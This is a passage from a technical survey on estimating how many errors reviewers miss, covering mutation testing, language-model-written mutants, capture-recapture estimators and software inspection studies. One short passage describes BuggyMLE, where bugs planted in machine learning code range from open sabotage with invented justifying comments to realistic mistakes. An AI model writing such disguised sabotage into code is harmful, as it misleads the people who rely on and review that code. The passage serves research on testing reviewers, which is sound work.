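The reason seems to be that most mutants have little to do with any given fault. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tests that failed because of each mutant with those that failed because of the natural fault. Half of the faults had at least one mutant that behaved almost identically. But only about 1% of mutants were even moderately similar to the fault, and the other 99% also counted towards the score.

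These low correlations are easy to misread. Each one measures how well the mutation score predicts whether a suite catches one particular fault, and a single yes-or-no result is largely a matter of luck. For the total number of faults that a suite catches, much of the luck averages out. Suppose the correlation is 0.15 for every fault, and the mutation score is the only thing that makes suites which catch one fault more likely to catch another. The correlation between the score and the total number caught is then

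*kr* / √(*k*²*r*² + *k*(1 − *r*²))

where *r* is 0.15 and *k* is the number of faults. It comes to about 0.43 for 10 faults and 0.73 for 50. Real faults won't fit this assumption exactly, but mutants can be poor at predicting individual catches and still be fairly good at ranking suites.

High mutation scores were also more useful than the correlations suggest. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of test suites with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. They were not significantly better for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults.

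Running all of a large project's tests can take hours, so developers use methods that put the tests most likely to find a fault first. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) compared eight such methods on the 357 Defects4J faults and on more than 35,000 mutants. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on natural faults, and how closely the two rankings of methods agreed depended on the program.

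The mutants also made the methods look about 20% better on average than they were on natural faults. The researchers then removed trivial mutants and redundant ones. A mutant was redundant if every test that caught a certain other mutant would also catch it. Of the 245,767 mutants that the tests could catch, 21,738 were not redundant. With this smaller set, the methods looked about 3% worse than they were on natural faults.

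Luo and colleagues measured how early the tests found faults, so these percentages aren't catch rates. But they show that the same rules applied to the same programs can produce mutants that are too easy or slightly too hard to find, depending on which mutants the researchers keep.

### Looking like a natural fault and behaving like one

If mutants are a poor match for natural faults, making them look more natural seems like an obvious improvement. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, checked whether it helps. They planted artificial faults with four tools in code that had contained 592 natural faults, and gave each artificial fault two scores. One measured how closely its text matched the natural fault. The other measured how similar its behaviour was, using the tests that failed:

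similarity = (number of tests that fail for both) / √(number that fail for the artificial fault × number that fail for the natural one)

If a natural fault makes tests 1 and 2 fail, and a mutant makes tests 1, 2 and 3 fail, the similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. A score of 1 means that both make exactly the same tests fail.

The two scores were almost unrelated. The artificial faults whose text was closest to the natural fault had an average similarity in behaviour of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for those whose text was furthest from it and 0.41 for a random selection.

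One of their examples shows why. A programmer forgets to check that a value exists before using it. A tool that learned from past bugs reproduces this fault word for word by removing the check. A simple mutation rule keeps the check but replaces its condition with "true", so the program always uses the value. The second version looks quite different from the programmer's mistake but behaves identically.

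For 417 of the 592 natural faults, at least one artificial fault made exactly the same tests fail. PiTest, a popular tool that uses simple rules, produced such a match for 65% of the natural faults it was compared on. DeepMutation, which was trained on about 787,000 past bug fixes, produced one for 10%. Part of this gap arose because PiTest made more than nine times as many artificial faults. But DeepMutation's faults were also easier to catch, with about ten more tests failing for each one on average, so learning from natural faults had not made them as hard to find as natural ones.

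Gay and Salahirad used a stricter definition of a match: the mutant and the natural fault had to make the same tests fail for the same reasons. They made 32,002 mutants by applying 31 rules only to the lines that developers had changed to fix 144 natural faults. Even on those lines, only about 10% of the mutants matched the fault, and only 51% of the faults had a matching mutant. Some rules produced matches much more often than others, so Gay and Salahirad suggest dropping the rules that performed poorly.

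Even if every natural fault has a mutant that behaves like it, tests may catch mutants and natural faults at different rates. A set of mutants could contain a perfect copy of every natural fault along with thousands of trivial changes that any test would catch. The overall catch rate for mutants would then be too high, and the seeding estimate of missed faults would be too low.

### Mutants written by language models

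Language models can make larger and more varied changes than fixed rules. *LLMorpheus* (2024) describes an early tool of this kind, which hides a piece of code, such as the condition in an "if" statement, and has a model fill the gap with different code. The paper argues for new kinds of mutants because the usual ones are coupled to too few natural faults.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared several such tools with older ones on 851 natural bugs, using more than 700,000 mutants. They measured, among other things, how often the tests that expose a natural bug also catch the mutants. The rate was 76% for mutants from language models and 44% for those from fixed rules. The best combination, their own prompt with a DeepSeek model, reached 91%.

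The models' changes were also more varied. Almost 70% of the mutants from Major, a tool with fixed rules, differed from the original by the smallest possible edit, compared with only 38% for one of the tools based on a language model. But more of the models' mutants failed to compile. About 98% of Major's mutants compiled, compared with 76% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Faults that don't compile are easy to discard, so this mainly adds work.

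These results are encouraging, but they measure the overlap between mutants and natural bugs, not the difference in catch rates. Many of the natural bugs had been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. A model that repeats a known bug will do very well in this comparison but may do less well on new code.

Some newer methods deliberately make planted faults unnaturally hard to find. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, a model sees a program's existing tests and has to write a fault that none of them catches. This finds gaps in the tests efficiently, but it would be useless for a seeding estimate, because the existing tests' catch rate on these faults is zero by design.

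The faults can also differ greatly within one collection. *BuggyMLE* (2026) had bugs inserted into machine learning code and scored each one from 1 to 5 for realism. Those scored 1 were open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. Those scored in the middle used a familiar operation in the wrong place, such as shuffling the examples but not their labels, which a careful reviewer would notice. Those scored 4 or 5 resembled honest mistakes, such as returning the order in which to sort a list of predictions when the program needed each prediction's rank. A catch rate for the whole collection would depend mostly on how many bugs of each kind it contained.

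Planting only the most realistic ones would avoid the obvious sabotage, but a high realism score doesn't guarantee natural difficulty.

### What carries over to readers

Catch rates measured with tests don't apply to readers. A test responds only to what the code does, but a reader has to work that out from the text. Deleting a line can make dozens of tests fail, yet a reader may never notice it is missing, as the AI systems overlooked several of Litvak's deletions. A wrong symbol in a rarely used part of a program can pass every test but be obvious to someone reading that line. The ratio of 1.02 for Space is therefore no evidence that people would find its mutants and natural faults equally hard to spot.

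A planted error's appearance may also matter more in review than in testing. Ojdanic and colleagues found that appearance made no difference to which tests failed, but a reader may notice a change because it looks out of place. The programmers in the *SWE-Synth* survey could hardly tell model-written bugs from real ones, but they were shown each bug with its fix, so the survey didn't measure whether they would have found the bugs.

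Other findings probably carry over, because they are more about the errors than about how people look for them. A planted error in a document can accidentally correct a natural one. Errors of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. Small, local changes can't imitate a mistake in the whole approach, and such mistakes were the largest group of faults that Just and colleagues couldn't match. In a research paper, the equivalent might be a study design that can't answer the question, because there is no single wrong sentence to plant.

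Mahmud's test of AI systems that review chip designs is much closer to what a seeding estimate needs, because the reviewers read the code and did not run it. The 12 models missed about three times as many natural errors as mutants, and ten of them missed more natural errors than mutants. Both kinds of error were in the same designs, so differences between designs can't explain the gap. The models also rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so the gap did not arise simply because they were more suspicious in one condition.

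Mahmud attributes the gap to the fact that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a natural error is part of code that a language model generated to look right. If this is right, the gap could be wider for longer and more fluent text, though chip designs can't show whether it is. OpenAI ran a similar test with a different kind of planted error, comparing inserted and naturally occurring bugs in model-written code.

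Mahmud's way of obtaining natural errors is also useful for measuring a detectability ratio. A simulation had exposed the errors before any reviewer read the code, so they weren't limited to those that readers find easily. Errors taken from an earlier review would have been limited in that way, which would have made the ratio too high. The organisers could use a trustworthy ratio to correct a seeding estimate, but they would need one for their own kind of document, planted error and reviewer.

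## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between reviewers

A team that doesn't trust its planted errors can compare what two or more reviewers found in the same work. These errors are all natural, so their realism isn't in doubt. But the estimate of how many errors every reviewer missed depends on whether those errors are like the ones reviewers found.

### Two reviewers

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 6 of these are on both lists.

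| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | ? |

The second reviewer caught half of the 12 errors that the first reviewer found. If the two worked independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the second reviewer should also have caught half of the errors that the first one missed. The second reviewer caught 4 of those, so there should be about 4 more that neither found, and about 20 errors in total.

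If the lists contain *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the number that both reviewers missed is about

(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*

Adding the *a* + *b* − *c* different errors they found gives *ab*/*c*, which is Pólya's formula.

Chapman's correction gives 13 × 11/7 − 1, or 19.4. The correction adds one to each count because C(*a*, *c*)/(*c* + 1) equals C(*a* + 1, *c* + 1)/(*a* + 1). This identity and the hypergeometric probabilities given earlier make the average of 1/(*c* + 1) equal to (*N* + 1)/((*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)), as long as *a* + *b* is at least *N*. Multiplying that average by (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) and subtracting 1 gives exactly *N*. If *a* + *b* is less than *N*, the corrected estimate is too low on average.

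With lists this short, neither figure is precise. Webster and Kemp's method of averaging over all possible totals gives about (*a* − *c* + 1)(*b* − *c* + 1)/*c* missed errors when both reviewers search for everything. In the example, this is 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so the number of missed errors could easily be 0 or 10 instead of about 4.

### Keeping the errors fixed and the reviewers independent

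Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, list four conditions for the simplest estimates of animal numbers. The population must not change during the study, animals must keep their marks, people must record the marks correctly, and every animal must have the same chance of capture. For reviewers, this means that the set of errors must stay fixed, errors must be matched correctly between lists, and every error must be equally easy to find. Reviewers must also report only real errors, a condition that ecologists can usually ignore because they can identify the animals they catch.

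Both reviewers need the same version of the document so that the set of errors stays fixed. If the author corrects the first reviewer's errors before the second starts, the two lists will have nothing in common. Other edits affect the estimate less. Suppose a document has 100 errors and each reviewer catches half of the errors in the version they read. If the author deletes a passage containing 20 errors between the two reviews, the lists contain 50 and 40 errors with 20 in common, and the estimate is 100, the original total. If the author instead introduces 20 new errors, the estimate is 120, the new total. But if the author does both, each reviewer finds 50 errors, only 20 are in common, and the estimate is 125, although neither version had more than 100.

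The reviewers must also work without seeing each other's reports. A second reviewer who sees the first one's marks may confirm them without much thought, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If the second reviewer instead skips passages that are already marked, the overlap is too small and the estimated total is too high.

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same things for the same reason. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested overlap estimates on computer logs from a system that also kept a true count of every action. The software that forwarded two of the logs was shut down at the same time, so both lost records from the same period. When Theodoro applied Chapman's formula to these two logs, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions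 too low, out of roughly 330. The shutdown didn't affect a separate record of what the actions had changed, and when Theodoro compared the logs with that record, the interval contained the true count in 250 of the runs.

Two runs of the same AI reviewer are much like those two logs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude each search ten small programs for security flaws five times. Their reference list came from a tool sold by their employer, Snyk, and may be incomplete and partly wrong. Across the configurations, Claude made 158 different matches with the list, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. One configuration found the same 25 listed flaws every time. It caught only 68% of the listed flaws on average, but comparing any two of its runs would give an estimated total of 25 × 25/25 = 25, which implies that it missed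 none.

Litvak also ran the general-purpose AI models three times on the psychology papers, and the extra runs found no further errors. Different models together caught 91 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best single model. Different models are therefore better for an overlap estimate than repeated runs, though they still miss some of the same errors.

### Mismatched reports and false alarms

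Reviewers may describe the same error so differently that nobody notices the match. If this happens to one of the six shared errors in the first example, the overlap falls to 5, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24, and the estimated number missed by both rises from 4 to 7. If someone instead mistakes two different errors for the same one, the overlap rises to 7 and the estimated total falls to about 17.

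Tal and colleagues counted a match whenever Claude reported the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place. That may be good enough for comparing models, but not for an overlap estimate, because two reviewers who found different flaws of the same type would appear to agree. In two of Theodoro's simulations, intervals based on exact identifiers contained the true count about 95% of the time. When records were matched by what they described, the intervals contained it 89% of the time in one simulation and 40% in the other.

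One reviewer may write that the statistics are wrong while another lists three separate mistakes in them, so the organisers should decide what counts as one error before they compare the lists.

If matching is impossible, two reviewers' counts from many documents can still provide an estimate, as Gadrich and Katriel (2017) show in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. When two reviewers check the same documents, both should tend to find more in the documents that contain more errors. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their counts for each document, then

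average errors per document ≈ (average *r*₁ × average *r*₂) / covariance of *r*₁ and *r*₂

The covariance measures how closely the counts rise and fall together. Gadrich and Katriel simulated 100 items with an average of 10 errors each and reviewers who caught 40% and 70% of them. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.5, and matching the errors would have reduced it to about 0.4. The method also assumes the number of errors per document follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the variance is twice the mean, the estimate will be about half the true figure.

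False alarms usually make the total too high, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. If the two reviewers in the first example each report three false alarms and none of them coincide, the lists contain 15 and 13 reports, still with 6 in common. The estimate rises from 20 to 32.5. In general, it increases by a factor of

1 / (first reviewer's precision × second reviewer's precision)

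In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of the AI checker's 316 reported mistakes, a precision of 83%. If two reviewers had that precision and shared no false alarms, the estimated total number of errors would be 44% too high.

When both reviewers raise the same false alarm, it adds to the overlap. If all three false alarms in the example were shared, the estimate would be only 21.7. AI reviewers do repeat false alarms. In all 25 of its runs on one of Tal and colleagues' programs, Claude reported that an attacker could tamper with database queries, but the function printed the query without running it.

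Discarding everything that only one reviewer reported would make the remaining lists identical, and the estimate would then be that no errors were missed. Someone therefore has to check the reports individually. For Tal and colleagues, this would have included 80 reports that Claude made in only one of five runs, out of 161 that weren't on the reference list. A report that isn't on the list can still be right. In all 25 runs on a different program, Claude reported another database flaw, which the researchers think is probably a real one that their own tool missed.

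### Hard errors and specialised reviewers

Even with a fixed document, separate reviewers and carefully checked lists, the estimate is too low if both reviewers find the same errors easy and too high if they specialise in different kinds, as described earlier. To calculate the size of the bias, let *p* and *q* be the two reviewers' chances of catching a particular error. Averaged over all *N* errors, the estimate is approximately

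*N* / (1 + cov(*p*, *q*) / (average *p* × average *q*))

The covariance is positive when both reviewers find the same errors easy and negative when they specialise in different errors. It is zero if either reviewer is equally likely to catch every error.

Suppose two reviewers check a document that contains 100 errors. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 errors and a 10% chance of catching each of the other 50. The table shows the average results when both reviewers find the same 50 easy to catch, and when each finds a different 50 easy.

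| | Same half easy for both | Different halves easy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each reviewer finds | 45 | 45 |
| Errors on both lists | 32.5 | 8 |
| Different errors found | 57.5 | 82 |
| Estimated total | 62 | 253 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 5 | 171 |
| Actual number missed by both | 42.5 | 18 |

The specialists miss less than half as many errors as the other pair, but the estimate of missed errors is over 30 times as high for them, so anyone who used the estimates to choose between the pairs would choose the one that misses more.

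A person paired with an AI system may be more like the specialists. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. Of the paragraphs flagged by at least one of three AI models, all three flagged only about 32%. Both results are based on flagged paragraphs, not confirmed errors, so false alarms may explain part of the difference.

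One remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately, if the organisers can tell which errors are easy. The two reviewers with the same strengths each find 40 easy errors, with 32 in common, which gives an estimate of 50. They each find 5 hard errors and share an average of 0.5, which also gives 50. But with an average overlap that small, most pairs of lists would share no hard errors, so the estimate for hard errors would be almost worthless in practice. The method works better for the specialists, whose lists of 40 and 5 have an overlap of 4 for each kind of error.

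### Three or more reviewers

With more reviewers, each error has a history, such as "found by the second and fourth reviewers only". Otis and colleagues describe the models that most later work uses:

| Model | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| M0 | Every reviewer has the same chance of catching every error |
| Mt | Some reviewers are better than others, but all errors are equally easy to find |
| Mh | Some errors are easier to find than others, but all reviewers are equally good |
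| Mth | Both errors and reviewers differ |

The *t* stands for time, since ecologists usually compare days of trapping, and the *h* for heterogeneity.

For Mt, suppose *k* reviewers find *n* different errors between them, and their lists contain *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on up to *n*ₖ errors. The estimated total is the value of *N* for which

*N* = *n* / [1 − (1 − *n*₁/*N*)(1 − *n*₂/*N*)…(1 − *n*ₖ/*N*)]

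The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one reviewer catches an error. With two reviewers, the solution is *ab*/*c*, so this estimate already allows for one reviewer being better than the other. M0 uses the average list length for every reviewer.

For example, suppose four reviewers list 18 different errors between them. Of these, 8 appear on only one list, 5 on two, 3 on three and 2 on all four. The lists have 35 entries in total, and M0 gives an estimate of 20 errors. But if there were 20 equally detectable errors, we would expect about 6 to appear on only one list, 7 on two, 4 on three and 1 on all four. More errors than expected appear on only one list or on all four. This could be because some errors were easier to find than others, but 18 errors are too few to be sure.

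The first-order jackknife is an estimator for Mh. If *f*₁ is the number of errors found by only one reviewer, it is

*N* ≈ *n* + *f*₁(*k* − 1)/*k*

For the example this gives 18 + 8 × 3/4 = 24. Leaving out one reviewer would lose the errors that only that reviewer found, which is 2 on average, so three reviewers would have found about 16. The jackknife assumes that the number of missed errors is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. If it is *B*/4 with four reviewers and *B*/3 with three, then 18 + *B*/4 = 16 + *B*/3, so *B* is 24 and the four reviewers missed *B*/4 = 6. Because *f*₁ can't be larger than *n*, the estimate is always less than twice the number of errors found, even if the reviewers missed nearly everything.

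Otis and colleagues tested their version of the jackknife on records of taxis seen over ten days in a city that had 420 taxis. It estimated 471, with a 95% interval of 418 to 524. They caution that the method needs many rounds of capture and plenty of recaptures. They recommend at least five rounds, which for a document would mean at least five reviewers, and few documents get that many.

Anne Chao's estimator also uses *f*₂, the number of errors found by exactly two reviewers. Its simple form is

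*N* ≈ *n* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For the example, this gives 18 + 64/10 = 24.4. If all errors were equally detectable and each reviewer caught only a small share of them, the number of reviewers who found each error would follow a Poisson distribution. Let *μ* be the mean of that distribution and *f*₀ the number of errors nobody found. Then *f*₁/*f*₀ would be *μ* and *f*₂/*f*₁ would be *μ*/2. Eliminating *μ* gives *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

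When errors differ in difficulty, those nobody found tend to be harder to find than those found once, so the true number missed is higher than this estimate. Chao's estimator is therefore a lower bound, apart from random variation. With only a few reviewers, the strict bound multiplies the added term by (*k* − 1)/*k*, which lowers the estimated total from 24.4 to 22.8.

Both estimators depend heavily on the number of errors that only one reviewer reported, and false alarms are likely to be concentrated among these single reports. If 3 of the 8 single reports in the example were false, the jackknife estimate would drop from 24 to 18.75, and the estimate from Chao's simple form would drop from 24.4 to 17.5.

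For Mth, Otis and colleagues had no estimator they considered satisfactory. They simulated six populations in which both animals and days differed. The jackknife's average estimate ranged from 12% too low to 20% too high, and the estimator for Mt was always too low, by 6% to 32%. Another option is a log-linear model, which describes how much the lists depend on one another. The statistician Stephen Fienberg had introduced these models to capture–recapture in 1972, and Otis and colleagues called the approach promising but did not cover it. With three reviewers, one such model estimates the number of errors nobody found as

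*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁ / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

For example, *n*₁₁₀ is the number of errors that the first and second reviewers found but the third missed. The model allows any two reviewers to have the same strengths, as long as the dependence between them is the same whether or not the third reviewer found the error.

The methods can be compared on the earlier document with 50 easy and 50 hard errors. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones will find about 63 different errors on average. The estimates from those average counts are:

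| Method | Estimated total (true total: 100) |
|---|---|
| M0 | 65 |
| Chao's simple form | 70 |
| First-order jackknife | 74 |
| Log-linear model | 78 |

All four estimates are too low, but those from methods that allow for differences between errors are closer. Fewster, in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture*, recommends designing the study so that a very simple model is enough, because more complicated models often perform poorly with realistic amounts of data. For a review, this could mean recruiting reviewers with different training and giving everyone enough time to read the whole document.

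### Different totals that fit the same data

A better model can't fully solve the problem, because different mixtures of easy and hard errors can produce the same lists. Suppose four equally good reviewers check one of two very long documents:

| Chance that each reviewer catches an error | Errors in document A | Errors in document B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 630 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 840 |
| 50% | 756 | 0 |
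| 70% | 0 | 360 |
| 90% | 70 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,456** | **1,200** |

In either document, the reviewers will find about 995 different errors on average: 373 found once, 318 twice, 212 three times and 93 by all four. But they will miss about 461 errors in document A and only 205 in document B. No calculation based on these lists can tell the two documents apart. Adding a fifth reviewer could distinguish them, but other mixtures would still produce the same average counts as each other. Chao's strict bound gives a total of about 1,160, below the true total for both documents, while the jackknife gives 1,275, too low for A and too high for B.

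In 2003, two years after related work by Huggins, the statistician William Link showed that simple, standard models can fit the data almost equally well but give completely different estimates of how many individuals were unseen (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016, *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*).

The same thing happens with real data. Over six days, researchers caught 68 different snowshoe hares, including two that they caught every day. Baillargeon and Rivest (2007), in *Rcapture*, fitted several models to the results. One allows for differences among hares and among days, and gives an estimated total of 81 hares. Another fits equally well but treats the two hares caught every day as exceptions, and gives 77. A third fits slightly less well and gives 90. The estimated number of hares never caught is therefore about 9, 13 or 22, depending partly on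 whether the two hares caught every day are relevant to estimating that number.

Later work, including a 2006 paper by Holzmann and colleagues, examined which restricted families of models do determine a single total. But choosing a family means assuming something about the missing individuals that the data can't confirm. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that researchers should state this assumption separately and justify it from what they know about the subject, and that they shouldn't publish an estimate if they can't justify any such assumption.

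Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating only the number of individuals (here, errors) whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above some threshold. This leaves out cases like the seven deletions in Litvak's papers that no AI system noticed. It makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove the ambiguity when there are few reviewers. With a threshold of 50%, document A has 826 errors above the threshold and document B has 1,200, although their lists look the same.

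For most reviews, it is reasonable to treat the estimate as a lower bound. Reviewers with similar training usually have trouble finding the same errors, which makes the estimated total too low, and errors that nobody could find don't affect the lists. The lower bound is safe to use only if someone has removed the false alarms and matched the reports correctly, and if the reviewers don't specialize in different kinds of error.

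With two reviewers, it is easy to calculate how much the estimate depends on assuming that they are independent. The odds ratio is the odds that the second reviewer catches an error the first one found, divided by the odds that they catch one the first missed. It is 1 if the reviewers are independent. The number of errors both missed is the odds ratio multiplied by (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*, and Theodoro uses this to put limits on the total. In the example with 12 and 10 errors, the reviewers missed about 4 if the odds ratio is 1 and about 8 if it is 2. In the example where both reviewers found the same half of the errors easy, the odds ratio was about 8.8. With that odds ratio, the reviewers who found 12 and 10 errors would have missed about 35.

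## How accurate overlap estimates were when the true number was known

A software inspection is a formal review of a document such as a program's specification, design or code. Several people first read the document separately and list the errors they find. They then usually meet to pool their lists, and after the author has corrected the errors, someone has to decide whether to inspect the document again. (The literature on inspections calls the reviewers "inspectors" and the errors "defects".)

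The decision matters because inspections miss many errors. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found only 57% of the errors on average. It also cites a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

Some teams compare the number of errors found with the usual number for similar documents, but a short list can mean either a good document or a careless inspection. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) points out that requiring a minimum number of errors per page may also tempt reviewers to stop once they have found enough to pass.

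In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed using capture–recapture instead. Reviewers already made separate lists before each meeting, so measuring the overlap took almost no extra work. Eick's team reported on 13 inspections, and in most of them reviewers had found between 20 and 50 errors. Nobody knew how many errors the documents contained, so the researchers asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers said they did. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers didn't know what they had missed.

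### Requirements documents with known errors

Briand and colleagues (1997) compared overlap estimates with a known number of errors in real software documents, which they believed nobody had done before. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues extended the analysis in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). The data came from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 12 software professionals in one and 13 in the other. The professionals read requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and two pieces of satellite support software. Each document was 16 to 27 pages long and contained 15 to 29 known errors. The organisers revised all four between the experiments, so the researchers treated them as eight documents, each with six to eight reviewers.

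The reviewers worked alone and never met. This let the researchers form every possible team of two to six people on paper and calculate what each team would have estimated. Six reviewers, for instance, make 20 different teams of three. The researchers measured accuracy by the relative error:

relative error = (estimated total − actual total) / actual total

The table shows the median for small teams, using the models from the previous section. A negative figure means the estimate was too low.

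| Method | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| M0 (all errors and reviewers alike) | −36% | −28% |
| Mt (reviewers differ) | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife for Mh (errors differ) | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife did worst with two reviewers, although it is meant for errors of unequal difficulty. This is because its estimate is then the number of errors found plus half the number that only one reviewer found, which can never be more than one and a half times the number found. If the two reviewers together find a third of the errors, the estimate can't be more than half the true total.

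With four or more reviewers, the methods that allow for some errors being easier to find than others had median estimation errors of 5% to 16%, while M0 and Mt still gave estimates that were clearly too low. Also allowing for differences between reviewers improved the estimates little. Briand and colleagues suggest that the NASA reviewers may have been too similar in ability for these differences to matter, and caution that they might matter in a team that includes trainees.

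They recommend using the jackknife with at least four reviewers. Chao's estimator for Mh was about as accurate on average, but Chao's methods occasionally produced very large overestimates. The highest estimate from any team of three was 15 times the true number. Chao's estimator for Mh also produces no estimate when no error was found by exactly two reviewers, which happened in about 13% of cases with two or three reviewers and 4% with more. The jackknife always produced an estimate when there were at least four reviewers.

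When an estimate of the total is off by 16%, the estimate of how many errors remain is off by much more, because the team has already found most of the errors. Suppose a document contains 29 errors and four reviewers find 22. An estimate 16% too low would be about 24, which implies that 2 errors remain when there are 7. The team needs the number remaining to decide whether to inspect again, and its estimate of that number is about 70% too low.

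The researchers also varied the number of errors by randomly selecting subsets of the known ones. This number mattered less than the number of reviewers. More errors made extreme overestimates rarer, but beyond 12 errors the median hardly improved.

These results partly contradict a 1993 simulation by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, in which the jackknife greatly overestimated the total and Mt did better. The simulation used five reviewers and documents with 100 errors. The NASA documents had far fewer errors, but real people reviewed them, so nobody had to assume what difficulties reviewers would have. The NASA results are therefore the better guide to inspections of that size.

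### Inspections with only two reviewers

Many inspections have only two reviewers, fewer than the minimum of four, so El-Emam and Laitenberger studied pairs in detail. They used a simulation instead of real documents, with 30 errors per document, and ran it 1,000 times for each of 48 combinations of reviewers' skill and errors' difficulty.

Chapman's formula did best overall. It always gives an answer, and it tolerates differences in skill. When one reviewer was nine times as likely as the other to catch each error and all the errors were easy, its median estimate was 10% too low, while M0's was 143% too high. But it couldn't cope with errors of unequal difficulty, as the median relative errors for equally skilled pairs show:

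| Each reviewer's chance of catching an easy error / a hard error | All 30 easy | 10 hard | 20 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% / 8% | 0% | −27% | −53% |
| 45% / 5% | −3% | −33% | −57% |
| 27% / 3% | −17% | −43% | −70% |

Overlap estimates can be far too low even with better reviewers. Two reviewers who each catch 72% of the easy errors still estimate only half the true total when two thirds of the errors are hard to find.

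El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that an estimate should be judged by whether it leads to the right decision, rather than by how far it is from the true number, because a team only needs to know whether to inspect again. Suppose two reviewers find 20 of 30 errors, or 67%, and the organisation requires at least 57%. An estimate of 24 errors is 20% too low and makes it seem that they found 83%, but the decision to pass the document is still correct. An overestimate can be harmless too. If the reviewers find only 10 of the 30, an estimate of 90 is far too high but correctly leads to another inspection.

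The argument depends on the threshold. If the organisation required 70%, the estimate of 24 would lead it to pass a document it should have inspected again. Since the estimates are usually too low, most wrong decisions will probably be of this kind.

The published version, *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (el Emam and Laitenberger, 2001), concluded that the best estimator led to relatively accurate decisions and did better than never inspecting again. Never inspecting again was easy to beat in this simulation, because the two inspectors found more than 57% of the errors on average in only 10 of the 48 combinations. In the other 38, always inspecting again would usually have been right.

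### Correcting estimates with past experience

If estimates are nearly always too low, they can be raised by the amount they fell short in the past. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) tried a version of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Their reviewers read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, and the ordinary estimates were too low. The researchers then divided the mistakes into groups and made a separate estimate for each, which reduces the differences in difficulty within a group.

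Separating mistakes found by more than 40% of the reviewers from the rest improved the estimates, though they were still too low. Separating mistakes found by only one reviewer made the estimates too high. Mistakes found only once have no overlap, so this second method needs a figure from earlier inspections to estimate how many more there are likely to be.

Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, developed a way to obtain that figure and tested it on C programs. Their estimates were significantly better than those from the standard method for Mt. This time the standard estimates were too high, which the researchers attributed to the reviewers having found nearly all the errors. A correction that always raised the estimate would have made the standard estimates worse.

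Briand and colleagues showed why a simple correction factor is unreliable. If past estimates had a median relative error of *r*, the natural correction is to multiply each new estimate by

*k* = 1/(1 + *r*)

For the jackknife with three reviewers, *r* is about −0.28, so *k* is about 1.38. Multiplying by *k* raises a new estimate of half the true number to only 69% of it, and makes a correct new estimate 38% too high. It also multiplies the variance of the estimates by *k*². With two reviewers, where the correction is largest, the jackknife's variance rose to 3.7 times its original value.

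To test the correction fairly, the researchers calculated each document's factor from the other seven documents. With three reviewers, the median error was close to zero, and more than half of the jackknife estimates were within 20% of the truth. These combined results looked good because estimates that were now too high for some documents balanced estimates that were still too low for others, so the correction didn't really help a team inspecting one document.

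This doesn't refute Runeson and Wohlin, who used past experience for only one group of errors instead of multiplying the whole estimate. But both methods assume that the next document will resemble the earlier ones.

### Confidence intervals and rival methods

A confidence interval can show that an estimate is imprecise, but the usual intervals don't account for a false assumption. For the earlier document with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, Chapman's formula gives a total of 61, with a 95% interval of about 58 to 64, although the true total is 100. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, examined intervals on data from two more inspection experiments and described when they can be trusted.

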